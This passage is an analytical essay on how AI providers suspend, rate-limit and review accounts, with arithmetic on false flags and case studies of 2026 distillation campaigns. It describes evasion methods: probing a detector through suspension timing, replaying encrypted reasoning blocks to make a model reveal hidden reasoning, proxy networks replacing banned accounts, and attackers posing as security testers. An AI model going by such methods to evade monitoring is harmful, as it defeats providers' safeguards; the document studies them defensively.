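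Operators can avoid most of this conflict by telling users that a restriction applies to their account, without saying which requests caused it. An attacker gains little from being told about a lower limit, a delay or a missing feature. Someone who knows that their limit has dropped to 100 requests a day can still send only 100 from that account.

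## Deciding whom to suspend, when and for how long

Suspension cuts an attacker off completely, which lower limits and slower answers do not, but a customer suspended by mistake also loses all use of the service. The fourth premise is that suspending suspects harms few honest users. Whether this is true depends on how many suspects are innocent and how quickly the operator corrects its mistakes.

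### From alert to outcome

Suppose a customer of a language-model service spends an afternoon asking for code that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. The customer may be writing ransomware or a backup program.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, versions of its language model that automatically check conversations for particular kinds of violation as they happen. If a classifier flags possible malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a few kinds of case, stop the reply altogether. One suspicious request is enough evidence for this, because the customer loses only one answer if the classifier is wrong.

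The operator needs evidence about an account as a whole before suspending it. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and examines the summaries together, which can reveal behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. It also compares an account's activity with typical use to find unusual spikes. But a backup program could look suspicious under both methods.

A human reviewer can look for the code's purpose. A request for a ransom note points to ransomware, while a function that restores the files points to a backup program. The reviewer can also check the account's age, payment details and any earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company considers the severity of a violation, past violations and legal requirements when it chooses a penalty. It says its staff "may" review flagged content, which allows for penalties without human review.

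O'Brien and colleagues see a case for automatic restrictions where harm develops fast, or where a company wants to be sure of keeping to thresholds it has committed to. They prefer human decisions where a case needs careful thought. It also matters how easily the operator can undo a step. A reasonable division of the work would be:

| Step | Can it be automatic? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | Yes | One flagged request |
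| Warn the user | Yes | Several flagged requests or one clear violation |
| Revoke a key or end a session | Yes | Signs of theft, such as sudden use from an unfamiliar network |
| Suspend for hours or days | Only if waiting for a reviewer risks serious harm | A pattern across the account and a second check that agrees |
| Ban | Only for mass-produced fake accounts | A severe violation, or a repeated one after a warning |
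| Decide an appeal | No | The original evidence and the user's explanation |
| Restore access | Yes | The end of a fixed suspension or a successful appeal |

OpenAI uses warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and users can appeal all three. For some violations, it warns the user first and closes the account only if the problem continues. A warning would suit the backup programmer, who could keep working and explain the code. But it would also give someone writing ransomware time to finish it, so a reviewer who finds a ransom note should suspend the account immediately.

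A suspension has to stop everything that acts in the account's name, so the operator revokes the API keys, ends open sessions and cancels running jobs. Some services issue session tokens that their servers accept without looking up the account. Those tokens keep working after a suspension until they expire, unless the servers also check a list of revoked tokens.

A suspended user needs a way to appeal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can log in to fill out an appeal form, export their data or delete their account, although Anthropic may restrict the export after some violations. An honest customer may urgently need that data, but someone who has stolen a session might want it too, so the operator should end all old sessions before offering the export.

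A useful suspension notice tells the user what kind of violation the operator suspects, when it happened, how long the suspension lasts and how to appeal. A programmer suspended over a backup program, for example, could appeal by sending the rest of the source code. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should restore the user's keys or issue new ones, delete the warning from the account's record, and note the explanation for future reviewers. Otherwise the next version of the backup program may lead to another suspension.

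How long a mistaken ban lasts depends on how fast the operator handles appeals. Anthropic has told users to expect longer waits than usual because of a recent launch and a rise in email.

### Why most suspects may be innocent

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers. If its detector catches 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest accounts, it will flag 950 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged accounts will belong to attackers.

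If the operator suspended all of them, it would shut out more than ten honest customers for every attacker it stopped. The fourth premise would still be true in the sense that 99.9 per cent of honest customers would keep their access.

In general, let a be the share of accounts that belong to attackers, t the share of attackers that the detector catches, and f the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged account belongs to an attacker is

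a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

When attackers are rare, this probability depends heavily on f. In the example, the operator would have to reduce f from 0.1 to about 0.01 per cent for half of the suspects to be attackers.

It also matters whether f is a rate per account or per request. Chen and colleagues used a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent per picture, so a customer who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. They noted that some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples had accepted a rate of about 5 per cent, or about 50 false flags per 1,000 pictures.

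A second check can greatly improve the odds that a suspended account belongs to an attacker. Suppose a reviewer looks at every flagged account and confirms 90 per cent of the attackers, but also 5 per cent of the honest users. A second reviewer with the same accuracy then looks at the confirmed cases.

| Stage | Attackers | Honest users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 950 | 10,000 | 9% |
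| First reviewer | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Second reviewer | 770 | 25 | 97% |

The operator lets more attackers go in exchange for this accuracy. The detector missed 50 of the 1,000 attackers, and after two reviews 230 can still continue.

The calculation assumes that the checks err independently. Running the same detector again on the same requests would add nothing, and a reviewer who sees only the flagged code may mistake the backup program for ransomware, as the detector did. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 honest suspects do work that closely resembles an attack, and the first reviewer wrongly confirms half of them and 5 per cent of the others. The confirmed suspects then include about 1,400 honest users, and only 38 per cent are attackers. A second check is most useful if it draws on different evidence, such as payment records or the user's own explanation.

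Reviewing the roughly 11,000 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would also take one person about a year of work. A large company can employ enough reviewers to do this, but they may not reach an urgent case soon enough.

The operator could suspend suspects first and review them later. When 9 per cent of the suspects are attackers, this is worthwhile only if stopping one attacker prevents more than ten times the harm that one mistaken suspension causes. That may well be true of an hour's suspension for someone who seems to be designing a pathogen. A permanent ban on the same evidence is much harder to justify for someone who seems to be collecting answers to train a model.

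### Suspending at once or later

An immediate suspension stops the attack, but the attacker can also infer from it that something in the last few requests triggered the detector. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who uses this to study the detector. The attacker opens an account, sends 51 pictures and checks whether the account is suspended, which shows whether the last picture was similar enough to the others to trigger the detector.

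In the most efficient version, the attacker sends 50 pictures, then sends pictures that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering the detector. An account lasts about 68 requests and yields about 5.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Chen and colleagues expected the attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough, and thought the method was unlikely to work. But at $0.26 for an American phone check, 5,000 accounts cost $1,300, so the method may be practical where accounts are that cheap.

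The operator can delay suspensions so that the attacker learns less from them. It can wait for a random number of further requests, or suspend flagged accounts only when their total number of requests reaches a preset count, such as a power of two. An account that the detector flags at its 1,100th request would then keep working until its 2,048th. The attacker learns only that the flag came between the 1,024th and 2,048th requests, but may get almost twice as many requests out of each account.

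Chen and colleagues therefore also proposed suspending flagged accounts only at preset request counts, which start at 50 and grow by 10 per cent each time. Under this rule, the account flagged at request 1,100 would be suspended at about request 1,161. The attacker gets at most 10 per cent more requests per account than with immediate suspension, so the strongest attack they tested would take about 88 accounts, compared with 97 under immediate suspension.

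They calculated that each suspension would then reveal at most 6.7 bits. This is more than the 5.6 bits from an immediate suspension, but the attacker would have to send roughly 100,000 requests per account on average to reach that maximum. With the short-lived accounts described above, each suspension would reveal only about three bits.

Even a short delay in suspending an attacker can allow a lot of harm if every request does damage, but ten per cent more requests make little difference if the attacker gains nothing until the end of a long search.

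In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, and had to decide when to suspend it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, at times carrying out several operations a second.

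Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Each ban could have warned the group to change its methods or switch accounts. But in one example Anthropic gives, the model took two to six hours to steal and sort the contents of a database, so an account left open for ten days could have been used for dozens of such thefts.

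Banning the accounts one by one therefore seems right, but it is hard to judge how well it worked because Anthropic did not say how many accounts it banned, how long they had been active, or whether the group came back. Fortune (2025) reported the same events, but relied on Anthropic's description of them.

### How long a suspension should last

A suspension's length should depend on the reason for it. If someone has stolen a key, the operator can restore access as soon as the account holder has secured the account. If the evidence is unclear, the suspension should last only until a reviewer has examined the evidence. A permanent ban makes sense for someone who deliberately attacks the model and would probably do so again.

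Temporary suspensions can add up to a long delay for an attacker who has only one account. The strongest attack that Chen and colleagues tested triggered 97 detections, so suspending the account for a week after each one would make the attack take almost two years. An attacker with 97 accounts could switch to another after each suspension without losing time, and could use them all again a week later.

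Under the same rule, an honest customer who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures a day may get one false flag a day, and would then spend about seven days out of eight suspended. An operator that wants to suspend accounts automatically should therefore require more than one flag, start with a short suspension, and lengthen it only if the problem recurs.

The operator also has to keep the account's old requests during the suspension. If it deletes them after 100 hours, an attacker suspended for a week returns with an empty history.

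### Eleven million bans

Anthropic (2026) reported that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The numbers for earlier periods were much smaller.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% | about 0.1% |
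| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

People who appeal are not a random sample of those Anthropic bans. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and someone who has done nothing wrong probably has more reason to appeal than someone who runs thousands of fake accounts. The share of all bans in early 2026 that were mistakes is therefore probably below 10.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts.

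Anthropic overturned 0.37 per cent of all bans, but the share that were wrongful could be higher or lower. Some honest users may have given up or gone to a competitor without appealing. Anthropic may also have wrongly rejected some appeals and given some guilty users a second chance. Some of the appeals probably concerned bans from an earlier period.

The totals also don't measure how well Anthropic detects attacks on its models. They cover every kind of violation, so a person who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who was copying the model. They leave out attackers Anthropic missed.

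From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans increased about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. The reason is unclear. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more generous with appeals. The earlier figures may not be fully comparable, because Anthropic mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy as grounds for action in its reports on late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), but also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported regions in the next report (Anthropic, 2026).

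OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes data on its services in the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says these data count warnings as suspensions. If OpenAI takes several actions over one piece of content, it counts each separately, so readers can't tell from the totals how many people lost access.

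Online platforms in the EU overturned a much larger share of contested decisions. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reported that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed about 30 per cent. These decisions include removing posts and making them less visible, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate.

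### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they suspend an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks their terms. The notice must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule applied and any use of automation. Online platforms, which also make users' content public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and may not let software alone decide them. Small companies are mostly exempt from these platform rules.

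It is less clear how much of an AI service the law covers. OpenAI reports on ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of customised chatbots, its developer forum and its video generator Sora, but not on the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of the Claude.ai website. A developer who loses API access for copying a model may therefore have to rely on the contract and the operator's own appeal procedure.

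In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties this brings, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties as risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. These may lead OpenAI to examine how its suspensions affect users' rights, but they don't give suspended users a new way to appeal.

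The law also lets users of online platforms take disputes to certified independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts complaints about suspended accounts only on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so a ChatGPT or Claude user would have to find another body.

A duty to give reasons limits how much an operator can hide from an attacker. The backup programmer can't usefully respond to a notice that mentions only a "policy violation", but can respond to one that mentions suspected ransomware code on a particular afternoon. The operator can give this detail without revealing how many flags led to the suspension. It can still delay a suspension to hide what triggered it, because it owes the user an explanation only once the restriction takes effect.

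### A business with one abusive user

A travel company might run a chatbot for 50,000 people on another company's model. If the travel company doesn't attach safety identifiers to its requests and one of those people tries to find jailbreaks, the model's operator sees holiday questions and attacks coming from a single account.

Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach a threshold. If the threshold is a fixed number, large customers will reach it sooner. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people would flag about 50 of the travel company's users even if none of them were attackers. A threshold based on the share of bad requests would be fairer to large customers, but would let an attacker hide among thousands of honest users.

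The operator could instead send the travel company the times and reference numbers of the suspicious requests and set a deadline for blocking whoever sent them. It would suspend the whole account only if the company failed to act or the danger was too urgent to wait. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend agreeing on fallback systems with business customers in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger people.

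Slow appeals are particularly harmful to a business. In May 2026 a developer, ChristianSherco (2026), wrote on a Google Cloud forum that Google had suspended a project behind an application with active business customers. The developer said they had fixed the configuration problem but, after seven days and several appeals, had received only automated replies. We have only the developer's account, and the suspension may have had nothing to do with AI, but a suspended AI customer could easily end up in the same position.

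### A security researcher

OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for a warning, but security researchers make such attempts as part of their work. A researcher can explain the purpose of the work, but an attacker can claim the same purpose. Members of the espionage group that Anthropic banned had told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

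When a user claims to be a researcher testing a system, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from the system's owner. The reviewer should look up the owner's contact details independently, since an attacker could supply false ones.

Researchers can avoid much of this by getting permission first. Besides the verification programme for security work, Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list exceptions to the usage policy and a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. If a researcher hasn't applied, a short suspension while the reviewer checks their explanation is fairer than a ban.

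### An attacker who gets someone else suspended

An attacker may also want to get someone else's account suspended. Suppose an image classifier uses Chen and colleagues' detector and cancels accounts at the first detection. A thief with a photo company's key would only have to send 51 near-identical pictures to get the company's account cancelled. At Google's old price, the pictures would cost the company about 8 cents.

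A competitor could attack the travel company without stealing anything, by typing forbidden requests into its public chatbot or by filing false reports. OpenAI accepts reports from users but warns that it may act against people who submit clearly unfounded ones.

The operator can check whether a customer has been framed by comparing the suspicious requests with the rest of the account's activity. If unusual pictures suddenly arrive under one key from an unfamiliar network, while use of the photo company's other keys stays the same, theft is a likely explanation. The operator can then revoke that key and leave the others active.

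OpenAI has a separate restriction for accounts that somebody else seems to have accessed, and advises the account holder to change the password and replace exposed keys. It asks people who appeal for the dates of any suspected intrusion and the steps they have taken to secure the account. An attacker could falsely claim that someone else used the account, so the operator has to check the claim against its login records. If the operator restores access with new keys and the same kind of attack resumes from the customer's usual network, the claim becomes much harder to believe.

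The travel company has no stolen key to replace. Unless it uses safety identifiers, anyone who can open the chatbot can put the whole company's access at risk.

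## How these measures fared against copying campaigns in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported that outsiders had tried to copy their language models by sending requests as customers do. These campaigns test all four premises at once. The attackers were well funded and used the same services as millions of honest customers. Nearly all the figures come from the operators, who decide what to publish.

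### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Each exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts.

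DeepSeek ran the smallest campaign, with over 150,000 exchanges. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, because a developer can use such grades to reward a model in training. It requested inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions too, probably to teach its own models to steer around censored subjects. Anthropic noticed that the accounts shared payment methods and had identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. It then used metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

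Moonshot collected over 3.4 million exchanges on subjects such as coding, data analysis and using software tools. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise them as one campaign. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot later concentrated on reconstructing Claude's reasoning.

MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

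Anthropic banned accounts, but the proxy services replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. At $0.26 for an American phone check, 20,000 new accounts would cost about $5,200. The network may have paid more, but the expense evidently did not stop it. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most.

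A request limit would have made little difference. Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which an account could send in less than a day under a daily limit of 1,000. To make the collection last a year, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to fewer than two requests a day. Some accounts sent far more than the average, though. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 requests from each. A lifetime limit of 1,000 requests per account would have forced Moonshot to obtain at least 3,400 accounts, but the one proxy network was running about six times that many.

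Individual prompts didn't reveal the copying either. In an example that Anthropic modelled on real prompts, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, as any consultant might. The prompt looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. An operator that examined each account separately might have seen about a hundred prompts on data analysis, as many as a busy analyst would send.

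Anthropic detected the three campaigns late, even though it could see activity across accounts. MiniMax's is the only one Anthropic says it caught before the copier released a model, and MiniMax still obtained 13 million exchanges.

### Four requests per user

OpenAI discovered a campaign that spread its requests much more thinly. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the working that a model writes down before it answers and that OpenAI hides from users.

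The attackers could try this because customers hold the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI sends the customer's software an encrypted block, and the software returns it with each later request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without OpenAI having to store it. The customer can't read the block, but the model can. In one method, the attackers avoided having to break the encryption by copying a block from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write out the contents.

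The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the copying activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed more than 4,000 users sending 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had completely stopped the activity by 28 July. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but doesn't know whether a single actor was behind all of it. It published no success rate, so it is unclear how much reasoning the attackers obtained.

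The 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days, or about four each, and no usable per-user limit could have stopped that. A limit of one request a day would have made OpenAI's service nearly worthless, yet the 4,000 users could still have sent all 16,000 requests in four days, and the wider cluster of 15,000 users could have sent them in two.

Suspending an account also does little if the attacker needs it for only four requests. Chen and colleagues' detector for image classifiers, for example, needs 50 stored requests from an account before it can judge the next one. OpenAI instead had to recognise the attack from a pattern that recurred across thousands of users' requests.

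OpenAI banned or restricted the accounts and tightened its controls on sign-ups. It also changed the interface so that no one could recover reasoning by replaying another user's encrypted block, and added checks that withhold answers that might expose reasoning. These changes matter more than the bans because they block the method for every account, including new ones. Independent researchers had found a related method in early July. They gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers tested this on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer reproduce the attacks after the companies acknowledged their report.

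Moonshot also appears in a threat report Anthropic published in September. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware. These included questions that people had put to Moonshot's own Kimi models, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Such requests are particularly hard to recognise as copying, because real people wrote them for their own purposes and they needn't resemble each other. Moonshot also saved encrypted reasoning and replayed it in new sessions, much as the attackers did at OpenAI.

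| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, copying Claude | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests to Claude for ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

The averages don't show a trend, because the campaigns lasted different lengths of time and the OpenAI figure counts only requests with an extraction pattern. But in all three cases the average is low enough for many honest customers to exceed it.

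Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. One account limited to 1,000 requests a day would need 100 days to send that many, but 100 such accounts could do it in one day.

### Disputed accusations

None of the companies Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. In July, Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

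The US government supports the operators' accusations. A White House memo in April described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning to American developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies from February, and believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes, but object to the coordinated extraction, the misuse of accounts and the attempts to get around providers' controls.

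Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain this, but the agencies should have said so. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used. Per-user measures can't protect that model because OpenAI published its parameters.

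Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and in July Moonshot denied the agencies' accusation that it had used a significant amount of data from the model to train Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, an operator would have had only a few weeks to notice the copying and stop it.

The operators have an interest in how people see these campaigns. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and a larger campaign strengthens that argument, but admitting that one proxy network had 20,000 fraudulent accounts on its service is embarrassing. The counts could be too low, because an operator misses accounts it fails to connect with a campaign, or too high, because it may include some honest customers by mistake. Whether the operators named the right culprits matters less here, because somebody evidently controlled thousands of accounts and the defences had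 to cope with them.

### Anthropic's measures of October

Anthropic later reported much better results in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026. It estimated from early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent.

Several of the methods restrict what customers can do with Claude's hidden reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Customers who have opened API accounts since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older Claude models, which have weaker safeguards, can no longer read the reasoning of recent ones. Only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it, so a proxy network can't pass the encrypted reasoning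 to an account in another organisation.

Anthropic also trained two classifiers to recognise requests that try, directly or indirectly, to get the model to reveal its full reasoning. Testers inside and outside the company looked for ways around them, and Anthropic fixed the gaps they found. The company says the resulting system is about as robust as the one that prevents Claude from helping to build biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

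Anthropic looks for related accounts by comparing their wording, payment methods and request timing. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. It also caps the usage of persistent abusers and charges for some blocked requests.

### What the percentages measure

The fall of 90 to 99 per cent is in the number of hidden reasoning tokens that copiers extract from Claude. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured this on its own platform and that nobody has independently audited the result. The figure excludes the ordinary answers that copiers collect from Claude and everything they collect from other companies.

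The estimate also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to notice. If distillers had moved half their work to a method that Anthropic's detectors miss, the measured amount would have fallen by half even though the distillers had lost nothing. They had little time to look for such methods before Anthropic published its estimate, because the restriction on new API accounts was then six weeks old. A distiller that can redirect half its traffic within a day may need longer to find a way past a new classifier, but it has a strong incentive to look for one.

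How much the copiers have lost depends on how valuable hidden reasoning is compared with ordinary answers. OpenAI studied this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. It trained two versions of one pretrained model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive computer security. One version learned from the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other from what users normally see, including final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use.

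The version with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it did better only when OpenAI let the models use the most computation tested. With less computation, the other version did better. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit how much hacking ability a copy acquires. That is a fair reading, but the results also suggest that a copier who gets no hidden reasoning can still train a useful model. A 99 per cent fall in stolen reasoning therefore probably reduces the value of what copiers take by much less than 99 per cent.

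The classifiers have a false-positive rate of under 0.1 per cent. Because classifiers examine requests, this probably means that they wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. The rate does not measure how many of the tens of thousands of account bans were mistakes. A ban may rest on signals such as a shared payment method or similar timing, which have their own error rates.

### How much the per-user measures contributed

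Anthropic's estimate covers all its new methods together, but the classifiers and the restricted access to Claude's reasoning probably account for most of the fall. Anthropic was already banning accounts before February, and the proxy networks replaced the banned accounts. Anthropic also attributes the fall to the restricted access, according to Reuters.

In OpenAI's tests of its own defences, such measures greatly reduced the success of attacks without any bans. OpenAI had six models attack its systems automatically and adapt to the responses. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. When they tried to extract the reasoning behind the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per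 cent. The success rates fell by factors of about 270 and 25, in the same range as Anthropic's estimate or above it. This was an internal test, so real attackers may do better.

Part of this protection still depends on the interface telling organisations apart, because the operator can't otherwise keep one organisation's reasoning from another. Authentication is enough for that, even if the operator doesn't know who really runs either organisation.

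Suspension also becomes much more effective once classifiers and other safeguards stop most attempts, though it is a serious obstacle only when they stop nearly all of them. Suppose an operator suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, and each attempt has the same chance of success. At a success rate of 54 per cent, an attacker gets about 12 pieces of reasoning from each account. At 0.2 per cent, the attacker needs about 50 accounts to get one piece. If an account costs $0.26, the accounts needed for a million pieces cost about $22,000 at the higher success rate and $13 million at the lower one.

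The effect of request limits also depends on how fast the operator bans accounts. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a day with a burst allowance of 100, an account that lasts a month can send about 30,000 requests, so an attacker who wants 16 million exchanges needs about 530 such accounts. If accounts last only two hours, each can send about 183 requests, and the attacker needs about 87,000 accounts. Passing 87,000 American phone checks would still cost only about $23,000. For ordinary answers, where no classifier blocks most of the attempts, an attacker can therefore overcome fast bans and strict limits together too cheaply unless the operator makes new accounts harder to get.

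According to OKdiario, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for distillation, and the pace rose markedly over the summer. OpenAI now tries to remove a whole network of accounts once it has confirmed a violation, which is better than banning them one at a time because the attacker can't move the work to the remaining accounts. But new networks seem to keep appearing, given the weekly totals.

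### What honest developers pay

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, where its own measurements show the filter is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker with a success rate of 0.2 per cent needs, on average, 500 requests to obtain one piece of reasoning. The attacker would pay for all 500 if the operator charged for every attempt, but for only one if blocked attempts were free.

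Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) noted that honest customers can also be charged for requests that are blocked. A developer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day would, on average, have fewer than ten blocked by mistake, and paying for those would add less than 0.1 per cent to a typical bill. A missing answer may do more damage than the charge if it interrupts a long automated job.

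However, the false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. A maths teacher who wants every step of a proof explained, or a researcher who studies how language models reason, writes prompts that look more like an extraction attempt than a request to translate an email does. If all the false alarms fell on customers who send 1 per cent of the legitimate requests, those customers could have up to one request in ten blocked. Charging them for blocked requests would be hard to defend, and Anthropic would do better to refund the charge when they complain.

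The restrictions on hidden reasoning also affect developers whom nobody suspects of copying. Some of Anthropic's customers had to adapt their software. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2, which ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. A developer whose programming assistant shortens old messages to save money might therefore lose the model's earlier reasoning and have to pay for it again. Uniform restrictions like these avoid suspecting the wrong person, but they burden every developer who used the feature.

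Anthropic also bears some of the cost, and says it has turned away significant revenue, including trillions of tokens of traffic. This makes it less likely that the company is exaggerating the problem for purely commercial reasons, although the amount is Anthropic's own figure.

### Proxy networks and cooperation between providers

Blocking a proxy network at one company may only move its traffic elsewhere. According to the advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, copiers reach American models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud companies, services that combine many models, and unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations". Some use software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Some intermediaries strip out information about the user, so the model's operator may not be able to tell who sent a request or whether that person was already banned on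 another route.

The agencies recommend that American AI companies watch for subscribers who use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum allowance, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. The first sign is meant to detect copiers who buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. These signs are useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but they are weak grounds for suspension because a start-up launching a product may also reach its limit on the first day. They also would not have caught an account that sent four requests in two days.

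A second recommendation is to subtly change the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the data is less useful to them. Anthropic had planned something similar for Fable 5 but dropped it after the criticism that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. The agencies also found copiers using sophisticated systems to check the quality of answers and detect such countermeasures, which counts against their advice.

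The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and intermediaries to share information about suspicious activity. This seems the most promising of their recommendations because it addresses the main weakness of per-user measures. A network that spreads its requests over five providers may look unremarkable to each of them, but a payment method or prompt template that appears at all five is much stronger evidence of coordination. In February, other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some of the campaigns. OpenAI worked with outside providers to act against accounts whose traffic passed through their services, and shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI still has to make sure that the models its partners host have the same protections as its own products.

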